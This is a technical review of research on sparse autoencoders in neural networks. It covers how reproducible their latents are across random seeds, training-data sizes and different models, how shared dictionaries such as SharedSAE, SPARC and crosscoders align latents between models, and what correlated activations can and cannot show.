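Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed for *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched latents across SAEs by encoder direction and separately by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and the two were similar enough. In an SAE with about 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents were shared. That figure covers all the latents, so it doesn't show whether those for common categories, such as faces, are among the 30%.

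The other 70% may matter less than you would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and lie in small subspaces that reappear across seeds. For example, one SAE might describe a plane with a horizontal and a vertical direction, and another with two diagonals. Both pairs span the same plane, but no direction in one pair would have a cosine above 0.71 with either direction in the other.

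### Attempts to make dictionaries repeatable

The Archetypal SAE, a 2025 design, requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. This limits the possible directions, which should make separate runs more alike. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) dispute this explanation in *Aligned Training*. Citing separate work of their own, they argue that the runs are similar because they start from the same k-means cluster centres.

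SAEs can agree closely just because they started from the same directions. In *Feature Lottery?*, the SAE's final directions have an average cosine of 0.895 with its starting ones. Two SAEs that shared a start and moved that far in unrelated ways would still have a cosine of about 0.80 with each other. A fair test of stability therefore has to change every random part of the starting point, including any clustering.

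Brzozowski and Chung's own method constrains the encoder so that the inner product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction is exactly 1. Ordinary training does not require the two to be related, and Brzozowski and Chung found that the product was near 1 for many latents but near 0 for a substantial share. Their method corrects the product by adding a multiple of the decoder direction to the encoder row. If the decoder direction is (1, 0) and the row is (0.2, 0.5), the product is 0.2, so the method adds 0.8 × (1, 0) and the row becomes (1, 0.5). Adding three units of the decoder direction to the input then raises the latent's score by three.

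This made the directions more similar across seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The measure was the average cosine between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour in the other SAE. Several latents can have the same nearest neighbour, so an SAE full of near-copies could also score well.

*Beyond SAEs* gives an example of that problem. It replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse activations for each input, because of a result on artificial data with 3,072 known directions. A TopK SAE recovered those directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but its encoder's activations had a correlation of only 0.86 with the true ones. Searching for better activations with the same directions raised the correlation to 0.95. The search barely helped when a larger dictionary had learned the wrong directions.

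On two image models and two small language models, the method reached an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between matched directions from different seeds, and an average correlation of 0.78 between their activations. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six types of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best type on each measure.

The full method penalizes directions that are nearly identical and active on the same input. Without this penalty, agreement between directions on CLIP was higher, at 0.85 instead of 0.78 in the largest dictionary, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were duplicates. Studies of stability should therefore report how many latents are duplicates.

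All these averages cover whole dictionaries. *Beyond SAEs* comes closest to studying categories when it tests how well the single best latent for each class detects that class, using six image datasets. On CLIP, its method scored 0.52 on a measure similar to average precision, and the best ordinary SAE scored 0.49. On DINOv2, the scores were 0.44 and 0.45. The method made dictionaries more repeatable but hardly changed how well single latents detected classes.

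One category latent changed more with dictionary size under this method than in ReLU or TopK SAEs. A CLIP dictionary of 3,072 latents had one for golden retrievers. In a dictionary of 12,288, six latents for features such as fur, tails and puppies had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.75 with that retriever latent. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same retriever latent at both sizes, with cosиne similarities of 0.99 and 0.98. This is a selected example, but it shows that agreement between seeds doesn't guarantee agreement between dictionary sizes.

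### More training data

A larger training set could also make the latents more repeatable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, as Paulo and Belrose had done. These are their results for Gemma 2 2B:

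| SAE | Training tokens | Both matchings give the same partner | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Most latents had a recognizable partner early on, but the partners became very similar only with much more data. Moderately similar partners can get different names. In one ReLU pair with a middling cosine, a language model described the first latent as responding to medical topics and the second as responding to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a cosine above 0.8, both latents responded to comparatives such as "more than".

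Reconstruction, by contrast, was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, and the best single latent for a labelled concept detected it about as well with 5 million as with 500 million. Scores for removing or editing concepts showed no steady improvement with more data. Two SAEs can therefore contain equally good detectors for a category even if few of their latents match closely. Finding a good face latent in both SAEs does little to show that their dictionaries agree overall, and low overall agreement is poor evidence that the face latent is unstable.

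These percentages compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data, so they aren't seed ceilings. They may also overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, such as 2,782. The numbering is arbitrary, so these matches would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights, which they probably did.

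More data might not be enough to make SAEs agree, even in theory. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples converge on the same directions under several conditions, including that the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its latents. If several dictionaries fit equally well, as with the two ways of describing a plane, training on more data need not produce the same one each time.

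### Sets of active latents

If single latents vary between runs, the set of latents active on an input might be a better unit of comparison. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether such sets follow human categories, but only within individual models and without retraining the SAEs.

The study used words from psychology experiments in which people had rated how typical each item is of its category, such as how typical a hawk or a penguin is of birds. The researchers placed each word in a short sentence, recorded which latents were active at that word, and measured how much the sets of active latents overlapped between words. They then grouped the words by overlap and compared the groups with the human categories. In their main tests, on Google's small language model Gemma 3 270M, the sets of latents recovered the categories no better than the model's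 ordinary activation vectors. The overlap between an item and its category name had almost no correlation with the typicality ratings, and the ordinary vectors also matched those ratings poorly.

The result covers all active latents together, so it doesn't rule out a good latent for birds. Suppose "hawk" and "penguin" each activate 60 latents and share only one, a bird latent. The bird latent is correctly active for both, but the other 118 latents are each active for only one of them, so the overlap is 1 out of 119, or 0.8%.

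Bolik and colleagues also tested whether the latents active on a word such as "shovel" stay active when adjectives make the description more specific, as in "yellow shovel". They built 200 sequences with up to five added adjectives and found that the active sets changed much more than people's judgements of the concept would suggest. (A TopK SAE has a fixed number of active latents, so it cannot add new ones without dropping old ones.) A category latent that seems reliable on isolated words may therefore need another test on longer phrases.

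### Agreement between language models

Ognev and colleagues provide reference values for feature agreement, using four language models with roughly one billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They trained a separate SAE with 32,768 latents on each model and paired every latent with its most correlated latent in another model. For comparison, they also paired the models' raw activation coordinates this way, as well as the latents of two Qwen3 SAEs trained from different seeds.

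| What they matched | Median best correlation |
|---|---|
| Raw coordinates of different models | 0.14 |
| SAE latents of different models | 0.45 |
| SAE latents of one model, from two seeds | 0.77 |

The median for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.40 to 0.51. Matching between models reached 58% of its seed ceiling (0.45 out of 0.77). On a longer test set, about 35% of latents had a match above 0.5 in another model. These figures cover all latents that fired often enough to measure, whatever they responded to.

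The 58% is easy to overinterpret because it depends on how it is calculated. Squaring both correlations to compare shares of variance lowers it to 34%, and measuring from the raw coordinates' 0.14 instead of from zero lowers it to 49%. The ceiling also depends on the matching rule, and rises to 0.87 if only mutual best matches count.

The ceiling comes from one pair of seeds for one model, and other models may have different ceilings. When psychologists compare two unreliable tests, they usually correct for a similar problem by dividing the correlation between the tests by the geometric mean of each test's agreement with a repeat of itself. If Gemma's seed ceiling were 0.65 and Qwen3's 0.77, the combined ceiling would be 0.71, and a correlation of 0.45 between the models would be 64% of that ceiling. The correction assumes that variation between seeds is random noise, which may not hold for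 SAEs.

Wang and colleagues found an average of 0.68 from Pythia to Mamba, compared with Ognev and colleagues' 0.45. Part of the gap may arise because Wang and colleagues searched every layer of Mamba for each latent's partner, while Ognev and colleagues compared one layer per model. Pythia and Mamba were also trained on the same dataset, which may have raised the average. Differences in how models split text probably explain less of the gap, because 93% of the text segments that Ognev and colleagues compared were single tokens in all four models.

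Lan and colleagues report a score of 0.70 for two Gemma models, but this is an SVCCA score, which measures how similarly the matched latents are arranged in the two models, so it isn't comparable with either correlation. Their scores for topics such as countries come closer to a test of categories, but a similar arrangement wouldn't show that any particular latent, such as one for France, had a close partner in the other model.

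### Agreement that neurons hide

The four models have much of their information in common, but they spread it across their neurons differently. When Ognev and colleagues fitted a linear map from all of one model's coordinates to all of another's, it explained 61% of the variance on average, even though the median for raw coordinates was only 0.14.

Longon and colleagues work out how much superposition can lower a neuron-by-neuron score. Suppose one network has a neuron for faces alone, and the best match in another network mixes faces equally with two unrelated features. If all the features vary equally, the correlation between the neurons is 1/√3, or 0.58. If both neurons instead mix two features equally, one faces and dogs and the other faces and cars, the correlation is 0.5, even though both networks may represent faces, dogs and cars perfectly well.

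In otherwise identical image networks trained on ImageNet from different random starts, replacing neurons with SAE latents raised the alignment scores in the deep layers, as it had in the larger toy networks. With linear regression, which predicts each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other's units, the scores rose only when SAE latents from one network were used to predict neurons in the other. This may be because a weighted sum cannot easily reproduce the exact zeros of a sparse latent.

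Liu and colleagues explain why two networks can score low on representational similarity without having lost information. If only k of n features are active at once, a network needs on the order of k × ln(n/k) neurons to preserve them, provided it mixes them suitably. For 1,000 features with 10 active, this is about 46, up to a constant factor. A network with 100 neurons could therefore preserve all the features, yet two such networks with independent mixtures would score only about 0.1.

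In their simulations, Liu and colleagues trained SAEs with access to the true features. When there were enough neurons to recover these features, those recovered from one network predicted the other network's activations almost perfectly. SAEs trained without the true features, as in real use, restored only part of the lost agreement. On DINO and CLIP, SAE latents again gave higher alignment than the raw activations. This fits superposition but doesn't prove it, because an SAE also provides many more units to compare or use in a regression.

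### Sparse and dense codes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that sparse codes often, but not always, align better across models than dense ones (the ordinary activation vectors). Their comparisons included models of different kinds of data, such as images and text. The exceptions suggest that superposition is not the only obstacle to alignment, since sparse codes should otherwise align better in every comparison.

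Neighbour overlap, one of their main measures, doesn't require matched latents. For each item, it lists the most similar items in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. If the lists for a beach photograph and its caption share four of ten items, the overlap is 0.4. A high score shows that the models group items similarly, which they could do without sharing a beach latent.

Bangachev and colleagues suggest that models represent the same set of attributes for each object, but with different directions and strengths, plus some error. A sparse code removes the differences in direction but not in strength, and the SAE can add its own errors. A sparse code can therefore align less well than the dense code it came from, as happened in Longon and colleagues' toy networks with only eight neurons.

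Some of the apparent advantage of sparse codes may come from removing an average vector. Bangachev and colleagues subtracted each model's average vector and rescaled the result, which consistently improved alignment between dense codes. An SAE's offset b can also remove an average, so researchers who want to know what sparsity adds should centre the dense vectors before comparing them.

They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones. The pattern was consistent with an error that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that occurs 100 times as often would have a tenth of the error. If this also applies to image categories, common ones such as faces should align better than rare ones such as oboes. However, the test used whole word vectors, not category latents.

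### What the averages leave unknown about categories

If the median correlation over all latents is 0.45, the correlation for face latents could still be 0.9 or 0.2. SAEs more easily recover properties that are common and have a large effect on the activations, which makes a high correlation for faces more likely. But one SAE may split faces by age and another by pose, or each may absorb a different part of the category. Face latents would then match poorly even though faces are common.

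The median for language models is also the wrong standard for latents that the researcher chose because they respond to faces. Latent 301 fires on 450 of the 500 faces and on 95 other images. Suppose latent 7,212 of B fires on 450 of the faces and on 100 other images, and that the two latents' errors are unrelated. They would fire together on about 406 images. If each latent's activation is constant whenever it fires, their correlation would be 0.73, simply because both are good face detectors. The observed correlation of 0.75 is far above the median but hardly above 0.73.

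To estimate the ceiling on agreement between encoders A and B for faces, a researcher could train several SAEs on each encoder and use half of the images to select the best face latent in each SAE. She could then compare the selected latents on the other half, within and between encoders. If face latents from different SAEs correlated at 0.77 within each encoder, a correlation of 0.75 between A and B would mean that little of the disagreement came from differences between the encoders. If the correlation within each encoder were 0.95, the same 0.75 would point to a real difference in how A and B respond to faces.

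## Training one shared dictionary for several models

Post-hoc matching compares two separately trained dictionaries, which may divide the same category differently. A shared dictionary avoids this by using one set of latents for all models. In most designs, each model still has its own SAE encoder and decoder, because activation vectors can differ in length between models, but latent 301 is the same latent in models A and B. The researcher runs every training image through both models and trains the two encoder-decoder pairs together, so she doesn't have to match latents afterward. But if latent 301 fires on faces in both models, she has to find out how much of that agreement comes from the models and how much from the joint training.

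### What forces the models together

The methods differ mainly in how they produce the code, which is the list of latent activations for one input.

| Method | What it encodes | What it reconstructs | What forces the models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | All models' activations, added into one code | Every model's activation from that code | There is only one code |
| Universal SAE | One randomly chosen model's activation per batch | Every model's activation from that code | One model's code has to work for all decoders |
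| SPARC | Each model's activation, with a separate code for each | Every model's activation, from its own code and from the others' | All codes use the same k latents |
| SharedSAE | As in SPARC | As in SPARC | As in SPARC, but half the time one model alone determines the k latents |
| Gated bottleneck SAE | Each model's activation, through a single encoder | Each model's activation, from shared and private directions | A single encoder, shared directions and a penalty for differing codes |

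Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024, and researchers mostly use them to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. A crosscoder adds the codes from the models' encoders and passes the sum to every decoder, which can hide a weak encoder. Suppose that on a face image, model A's encoder contributes 2.9 to the face latent and model B's contributes 0.1. Both decoders receive 3.0, so B's decoder can reconstruct the face component even though nearly all the information about the face came from A.

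In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) avoid the sum by encoding one model at a time. However, Dhimoila, Boutin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that this method does not require A and B to produce the same code. Early in training, A's encoder might start to use latent 301 for faces while B's starts to use latent 7,212. Each decoder can then learn its model's face direction for both latents. Each model's code then reconstructs the other's activations, even though no latent fires on faces in both models.

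SPARC, which Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini developed for image and text models, discourages such duplicates by selecting latents jointly. It adds up the models' codes, finds the k latents with the largest totals, and sets all others to zero in every model. Each model keeps its own activations for the k latents. A duplicate face latent would take up a second of the k places for both models, so a dictionary with only one face latent can use that place for a different latent.

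### SharedSAE's selection rule and loss

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on their four language models, with 32,768 latents and k = 128. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers first cut the text into short pieces that end at a token boundary in all four. For example, if one model has "1989" as a single token and another has "198" and "9", the piece is "1989". They used each model's activation at its last token in the piece.

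Model m's encoder works like that of an ordinary TopK SAE up to the ReLU step, turning the activation vector x_m into latent activations a_m. The next step picks the set I of k latents that all the models will use. At each training step, one of two rules applies, each with a probability of one half:

joint: I = TopK(Σ_m a_m / (‖a_m‖ + ε))

solo: I = TopK(a_u), where u is one model picked at random

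Dividing by the length ‖a_m‖ keeps a model with large activations from determining I alone, and the small number ε only prevents division by zero. Suppose k = 1, A's activations on three latents are (40, 30, 0) and B's are (0, 3, 4). The plain sum is (40, 33, 4), so the first latent is selected even though B's activation on it is zero. After division by the lengths, which are 50 and 5, the sum is (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), so the second latent, which is active in both models, is selected.

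Each model's decoder then reconstructs that model's activation, and also tries to do so from every other model's code:

x_hat_m = W_dec,m (a_m restricted to I) + b_m

x_hat_m→n = W_dec,n (s × a_m restricted to I) + b_n

The factor s adjusts for the different scales of the two models' codes. The loss adds up the errors:

loss = (1/N) Σ_m e(x_m, x_hat_m) + λ/(N(N − 1)) Σ_m≠n e(x_n, x_hat_m→n) + L_aux/32

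Here N is the number of models, e(x, x_hat) = ‖x − x_hat‖² / ‖x‖², and L_aux is a term that revives dead latents. With four models and λ = 1, the average error over the 12 cross-reconstructions has the same weight as the average over the 4 ordinary reconstructions.

In a smaller version of the experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed these components one at a time. Without the division by length, Gemma supplied 93% of the sum that determines the selection, while Llama and OLMo supplied almost nothing. Without the solo rule, Gemma's reconstruction score when it selected latents alone fell from 0.73 to 0.16. Without cross-reconstruction, the median correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the variance in one model's activations explained by another model's code fell from 60% to 4%. Cross-reconstruction therefore produces part of the agreement between models, which matters when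 comparing SharedSAE with separately trained SAEs.

### Why joint selection inflates agreement

Joint selection makes a latent available to all models on the same inputs, which can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose the joint rule selects latent 301 on 500 of the 10,000 images. On those images, its activation averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1 in both A and B, but the strengths in the two models are unrelated. On the other 9,500 images, both activations are zero. The correlation over all images is then 0.90, although nothing about the strength in A predicts the strength in B. (The selection cannot make a latent fire if a model's encoder gives it zero, so some agreement between the encoders is still necessary.)

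Solo selection removes this advantage, because each model's own activations determine which latents stay on. It is also the realistic test for a researcher who wants to analyse one model without running the others. Ognev and colleagues measured explained variance both ways:

| Method | Mean of four models, joint | Mean, solo | Gemma, joint | Gemma, solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | – | 0.83 | – | 0.87 |
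| SharedSAE | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.76 | – | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

SharedSAE loses little compared with four separate SAEs, and solo selection does not harm it. SPARC gets much worse under solo selection, especially on Gemma. SPARC discards the length of each activation vector, and the table's figures restore the true length. With one typical length per model instead, SPARC's means drop to 0.64 and 0.49. These comparisons come from the developers of a competing method, who had to adapt SPARC to language models. They used its original code and trained it for longer than the usual recipe, but SPARC's own developers might have found better settings.

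The correlations between models changed even more. SharedSAE's median was 0.90 under joint selection and 0.79 under solo selection, while SPARC's fell from 0.94 to 0.00. Despite SPARC's median of zero, all four models still selected 49 of the same 128 latents on a typical token, compared with 59 for SharedSAE and about 3 by chance. Joint selection had used only about 7,600 of SPARC's latents. When selecting alone, Gemma stayed within roughly that set, and pairs of models that included Gemma had median correlations of 0.74 to 0.77. The other three models used 23,000 to 31,000 latents when they selected alone, most of which joint selection had never used. These rarely firing latents outnumbered the rest and pulled the overall median to zero.

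SharedSAE's 0.79 is well above the 0.45 that Ognev and colleagues found by matching separate SAEs, and slightly above the seed ceiling of 0.77. SharedSAE's training rewarded agreement, whereas the two SAEs behind the seed ceiling were free to divide the activations differently, so the higher score doesn't mean that four different models agree more closely than one model agrees with itself. It shows that a single set of latents can describe all four models well, but not that training on each model separately would have produced those latents.

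The scarcity of model-specific latents should be read with the same caution. Ognev and colleagues found 1,144 latents that only one model selected on at least 0.1% of tokens. Most of these still correlated well with the other models' activations under joint selection. For the 66 that did not, they checked the encoders' raw responses and found that only 24 responded in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. But a latent that serves only one model does not help with the cross-reconstructions, so training would tend to remove it even if it represented something real.

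The agreement carried over to Wikipedia text, which SharedSAE had not been trained on, with a median solo correlation of 0.72. SharedSAE's code also carried more information between models than the linear map between their activations. The linear map explained 61% of the variance, while the code of a less fully trained version of SharedSAE explained 73%.

### A test on ten content categories

Category detectors may not transfer between models even when correlations over all latents are high. Ognev and colleagues therefore assigned positions in held-out text to ten content categories. For each model and category, they took the five latents that detected the category best, then measured how well the same latents detected it in the other three models. Retention is the average precision in the other model divided by the average precision in the original one. This gives 600 comparisons (4 models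 × 10 categories × 5 latents × 3 receiving models).

Pooled retention was 1.000. By category, it ranged from 0.990 to 1.000, so a latent that detected a category in one model detected it almost equally well in the others. As a control, they repeated the test with separate SAEs and used each latent's best post-hoc match in the other model. The control's pooled retention was 0.973, but it varied much more. In six categories it was between 0.98 and 1.04, and in the other four it was 0.78, 0.81, 0.85 and 0.91. (A value above 1 means that the partner was the better detector.)

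The control did surprisingly well, given that its SAEs' latents had a median correlation of only 0.45. Two detectors can be equally good without matching closely, and the selected detectors may also match better than typical latents. A shared dictionary therefore improves category detection much less than the rise in correlation from 0.45 to 0.79 suggests, though the gain is substantial in a few categories.

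Retention also doesn't measure how good the detectors were to begin with. In the original model, their average precision ranged from 0.15 to 0.43 across categories. A latent that scores 0.15 in both models has perfect retention, but it is no better than a random ranking if the category covers about 15% of positions.

### Labels that hold in several models

If a latent means the same thing in every model, a researcher has to describe it only once. Ognev and colleagues tested this on 100 latents, chosen to include common and rare ones. A language model described each latent from the examples that activated it most strongly, and an automated evaluation then scored the descriptions in each of the four models. One score, clarity, measures whether a description is specific and unambiguous.

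Only about 17% of the shared descriptions reached a clarity of 0.9 in at least one model. These averaged 0.85 across all four models, including any in which they reached 0.9. If a description passed in just one model, with a clarity of 0.98, its average in the other three would be about 0.81. So most clear descriptions transferred fairly well, but most latents had no clear description. This was also true of separate SAEs. For any one model, 4% to 10% of their descriptions reached 0.9, compared with 11% for SharedSAE.

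A second test gave a better result, but on a more favourable sample. Ognev and colleagues selected 90 latents, mostly ones that all the models used and whose activations correlated well. They described each latent four times, each time using a different model's strongest examples, and compared the descriptions only afterwards. For 88 of the 90, all four descriptions named the same concept. Only 15 of the 90 stood for abstract topics or patterns of discourse, while the rest responded to words, phrases or grammar.

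Ognev and colleagues also searched for latents that represent particular concepts, starting from 13 kinds reported in earlier studies. For each kind they wrote eight pairs of texts. They kept a latent only if it responded to the difference within the pairs in all four models and its strongest examples in other text confirmed the concept. Most candidates failed, and they report six that passed. One of the six came from pairs about moral wrongdoing and distress, but they labelled it general negative affect because its strongest examples included "terrible" in a sentence about cancer and "harsh" in one about a military occupation. Without the check on other text, a researcher could easily have reported it as a latent for moral violations shared by four models.

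### Adding a model to a finished dictionary

A shared dictionary would save more work if new models could use it without changing the existing latents. To add a model, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything already trained and train only an encoder, a decoder and offsets for the new model. The original models jointly select the active latents half the time, and the new model's own activations determine them the other half.

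They first left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the remaining three, and added the fourth afterwards. Under solo selection, the added models reached 97% to 98% of the explained variance of their own separate SAEs. The median correlation with the original models was 0.785, the same as when all four had trained together. They then added three newer or modified models to the four-model dictionary:

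| Added model | How it differs | Explained variance relative to its own SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Most layers use a different form of attention | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Further training to follow instructions | 101% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | Comes from a company with no model in the original four | 101% |

Without the solo half of the training, Qwen3.5 reached an explained variance of only 0.35 when it selected latents alone, compared with 0.78 with it. Mapping a new model's activations onto those of an original model worked much less well than training an encoder and decoder for the new model. For Gemma, the mapping recovered 69% of the explained variance of Gemma's own SAE, compared with 98% for the trained encoder and decoder.

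This is better evidence than the original training that the latents suit different models, because the new model had no influence on what the latents represent. But its encoder still learned to reproduce latents that the other models had fixed. Like a classifier trained on labels, an encoder row can learn to detect any property that a weighted sum of the model's activations reveals. The result therefore shows that the new model contains the information, but an SAE trained on that model alone might not give the property its own latent. Adding a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the agreement depends on what the model has learned.

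### One set of directions for all models

In SharedSAE, each latent has a separate direction in each model, and the arrangement of these directions is only moderately similar between models. For the latents that all four models use, representational similarity between the directions is 0.31, compared with 0.00 after shuffling. Zhu and Luo (2026) argue in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* that such a dictionary shares only the numbering of its latents, and they try to share the directions as well.

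Their method first uses a fixed random projection to give all the models' activation vectors the same length. A single TopK encoder then produces the code. Each latent has a gate g between 0 and 1, the same for all models and inputs, which splits its activation z into a shared part gz and a private part (1 − g)z. One decoder turns the shared parts into a reconstruction for every model, and each model has its own decoder for the private parts. Training penalizes gates far from both 0 and 1. It also rewards good reconstruction from the shared part alone, and codes that use the same latents at similar strengths in different models.

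On three image models (ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2), the shared part explained about 54% of the variance, and the shared and private parts together explained 60%. An ordinary SAE explained 71%. Zhu and Luo compare the 54% with the cross-reconstruction scores of SPARC (41%) and the Universal SAE (20%). The comparison is uneven because their method reconstructs a model's activation from that model's own code, while cross-reconstruction uses a different model's code.

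A random projection doesn't align the models, so the projected face directions of A and B will usually be almost perpendicular. The best single direction for both lies halfway between them and recovers only half the variance of each model's face component. To recover more, the shared dictionary needs additional latents that fire for only one of the two models. A latent in the shared part may therefore fire mainly for one model, and a researcher would have to check each latent.

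Retrieval tests whether the shared parts match between models. Zhu and Luo took the shared reconstruction of an image from one model and searched for the most similar reconstructions from another. The search found the same image up to about 100 times as often as chance, without further training. With 50,000 images, however, 100 times chance would still make the top result correct only 0.2% of the time. The comparison with the projected activations adds little, because unrelated random projections should do no better than chance.

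They also reused the dictionary for CLIP, which was not part of the original training. They froze the encoder, the gate and the shared decoder, and trained only a linear map into the common space and a private decoder. The shared part explained 48% to 50% of CLIP's variance, and both parts together explained 83%. CLIP therefore relied more on its private directions than the three original models did.

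### Translating activations and sharing latents

Reports that a shared dictionary "aligns" models can refer to different achievements. Dhimoila and colleagues separate four, depending on whether the models share activations or latents, and whether they do so for each input or only on average:

| | For each input | Only in distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | A's code, decoded for B, gives B's activation for the same image | The decoded vectors are distributed like B's activations |
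| Concept consistency | A and B give the same code for the same image | A's codes are distributed like B's codes |

If a latent's activations have the same distribution in two models, that is much weaker agreement than if they match on each input. Suppose 5% of the images show faces and another 5% show dogs. Latent 301 could fire on the faces in model A and on the dogs in model B, equally often and equally strongly. Its activations would then have the same distribution in both models, even though it represented a different category in each.

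E_A and D_A are A's encoder and decoder, and E_B and D_B are B's. If both SAEs reconstruct perfectly and produce the same codes, translation works, because D_B(E_A(x_A)) = D_B(E_B(x_B)) = x_B. Perfect translation implies identical codes only if different codes always give different reconstructions. Duplicate latents violate that condition, for example when both decoders learn the face direction for latent 301 and again for latent 7,212.

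Dhimoila and colleagues built a benchmark called InterVenchA to measure these properties. One test trains an ImageNet classifier on only a few of A's latents. To test concept consistency, it applies the same weights to the same-numbered latents in B. To test translation, it uses the weights to combine B's decoder directions and applies the result to B's activations. Other tests identify the latents that matter for one task in A, remove them in B, and check whether performance on that task falls while performance on other tasks is preserved. A separate extraction score measures how good each SAE is within its own model.

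They compared several training methods on ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using ImageNet images:

| Training | Extraction | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| With a translation loss | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| With a consistency loss | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| With both losses | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| With both losses, in distribution only | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
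| Crosscoder, summed codes | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Crosscoder, one model's code | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Universal SAE | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Coupled SAE, 0.1% of images paired | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Training for translation gave little concept consistency, and training for concept consistency gave almost no translation. The Universal SAE was much better at translation than at concept consistency, as expected from the duplicate-latent argument. The crosscoder seemed to have high concept consistency when the models' codes were summed, but summing gives both models exactly the same code. Its concept consistency disappeared when each model was encoded alone, much as SPARC's reconstruction of Gemma got worse under solo selection.

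Another possible check is to translate model A's activations into model B's and back, then compare the result with the original. Dhimoila and colleagues found this check misleading. SAEs trained only for reconstruction scored 0.56 on the round trip despite having almost no alignment, while those trained for translation scored 0.12.

The paper's own method, the Coupled SAE, combines losses for individual pairs with losses that compare distributions. The pair losses need activations from both models for the same image, but only one image in a thousand was paired, or roughly 1,200 of about 1.2 million training images. The distribution losses used all images. Those few pairs were enough for the method to reach 0.74 on translation and 0.80 on concept consistency. The distribution losses alone did not reach either score. In the example with faces and dogs, even a few face images shown to both models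 would reveal that latent 301 doesn't match.

The Coupled SAE's concept consistency was higher than the 0.62 from training with both losses on fully paired images, but the fully paired version lacked the distribution losses, so this comparison doesn't show that fewer pairs are better. In tests that varied only the share of paired images, reducing it to as little as one in a thousand made little difference.

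The experiment was also easier than a typical case with few pairs, because both models received the same images. Dhimoila and colleagues created unpaired data by shuffling the order of the images separately for each model. If A's images had come from news photographs and B's from holiday albums, faces would have been more common in one set than in the other. A loss that makes latent 301 fire equally often in both models would then make it track faces less closely in at least one of them.

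Only a few pairs may be available when one model processes images and the other processes text. For CLIP, whose image and text vectors already lie in the same space, an earlier method, SAE-A, uses one encoder and one decoder for both, so each latent has the same direction for photographs and captions. The Coupled SAE allows the directions to differ, so it can also connect models that were trained separately.

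Dhimoila and colleagues used a shared dictionary to connect DINOv2 with a text encoder. They translated image activations into the text encoder's space and classified ImageNet photographs without labelled examples. Their accuracy matched the reported accuracy of an earlier method that connects image and text models with an ordinary neural network instead of an SAE. Because this experiment tests translation, it doesn't show whether a photograph of a beach and the word "beach" activate the same latent.

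## What correlated activations can and cannot show

Matching separate dictionaries and training a shared one both give the researcher a latent in A and a latent in B whose activations are correlated. Whether that correlation is enough evidence depends on what she wants to claim. The table lists five claims about faces, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Observation that supports it | What could still be true |
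|---|---|---|
| Both models distinguish faces from other things | A classifier trained on each model's activations detects faces in new images | Neither SAE has a face latent |
| Each SAE has a latent that does so | One latent in each has high precision and recall on held-out images | The latents agree only on which images show faces |
| The two latents vary together among faces | Their activations correlate across the face images alone | Both follow something else that varies among these faces, such as blur |
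| They respond alike to new kinds of input | They still agree on drawings, statues, wall sockets and edited photographs | One of them has no effect on its model's output |
| They play the same role in their models | None | – |

The claims are ordered by how much evidence each needs, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, if later layers respond only to whether a latent is active, two face latents could play the same role even if their activation strengths are unrelated across faces.

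Activations alone can't establish that two latents have the same role. As an extreme case, suppose B is a copy of A, except that B's later layers ignore the direction of latent 301. At the layer where the researcher trained her SAEs, the two models have identical activations for every image, so the latents have a correlation of exactly 1. Yet removing latent 301 would change A's output but not B's.

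Recording the outputs as well doesn't solve the problem. If B identifies people correctly, latent 301 will correlate with its answers because both depend on whether the picture shows a face. B may still be using other latents to identify them.

Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, with an SAE for a model that encodes 3D objects. Many latents were active in only one region of an object. This could have happened simply because neighbouring points pass through the encoder in similar ways, so the researchers changed the latents and looked at the effect on the reconstructed object.

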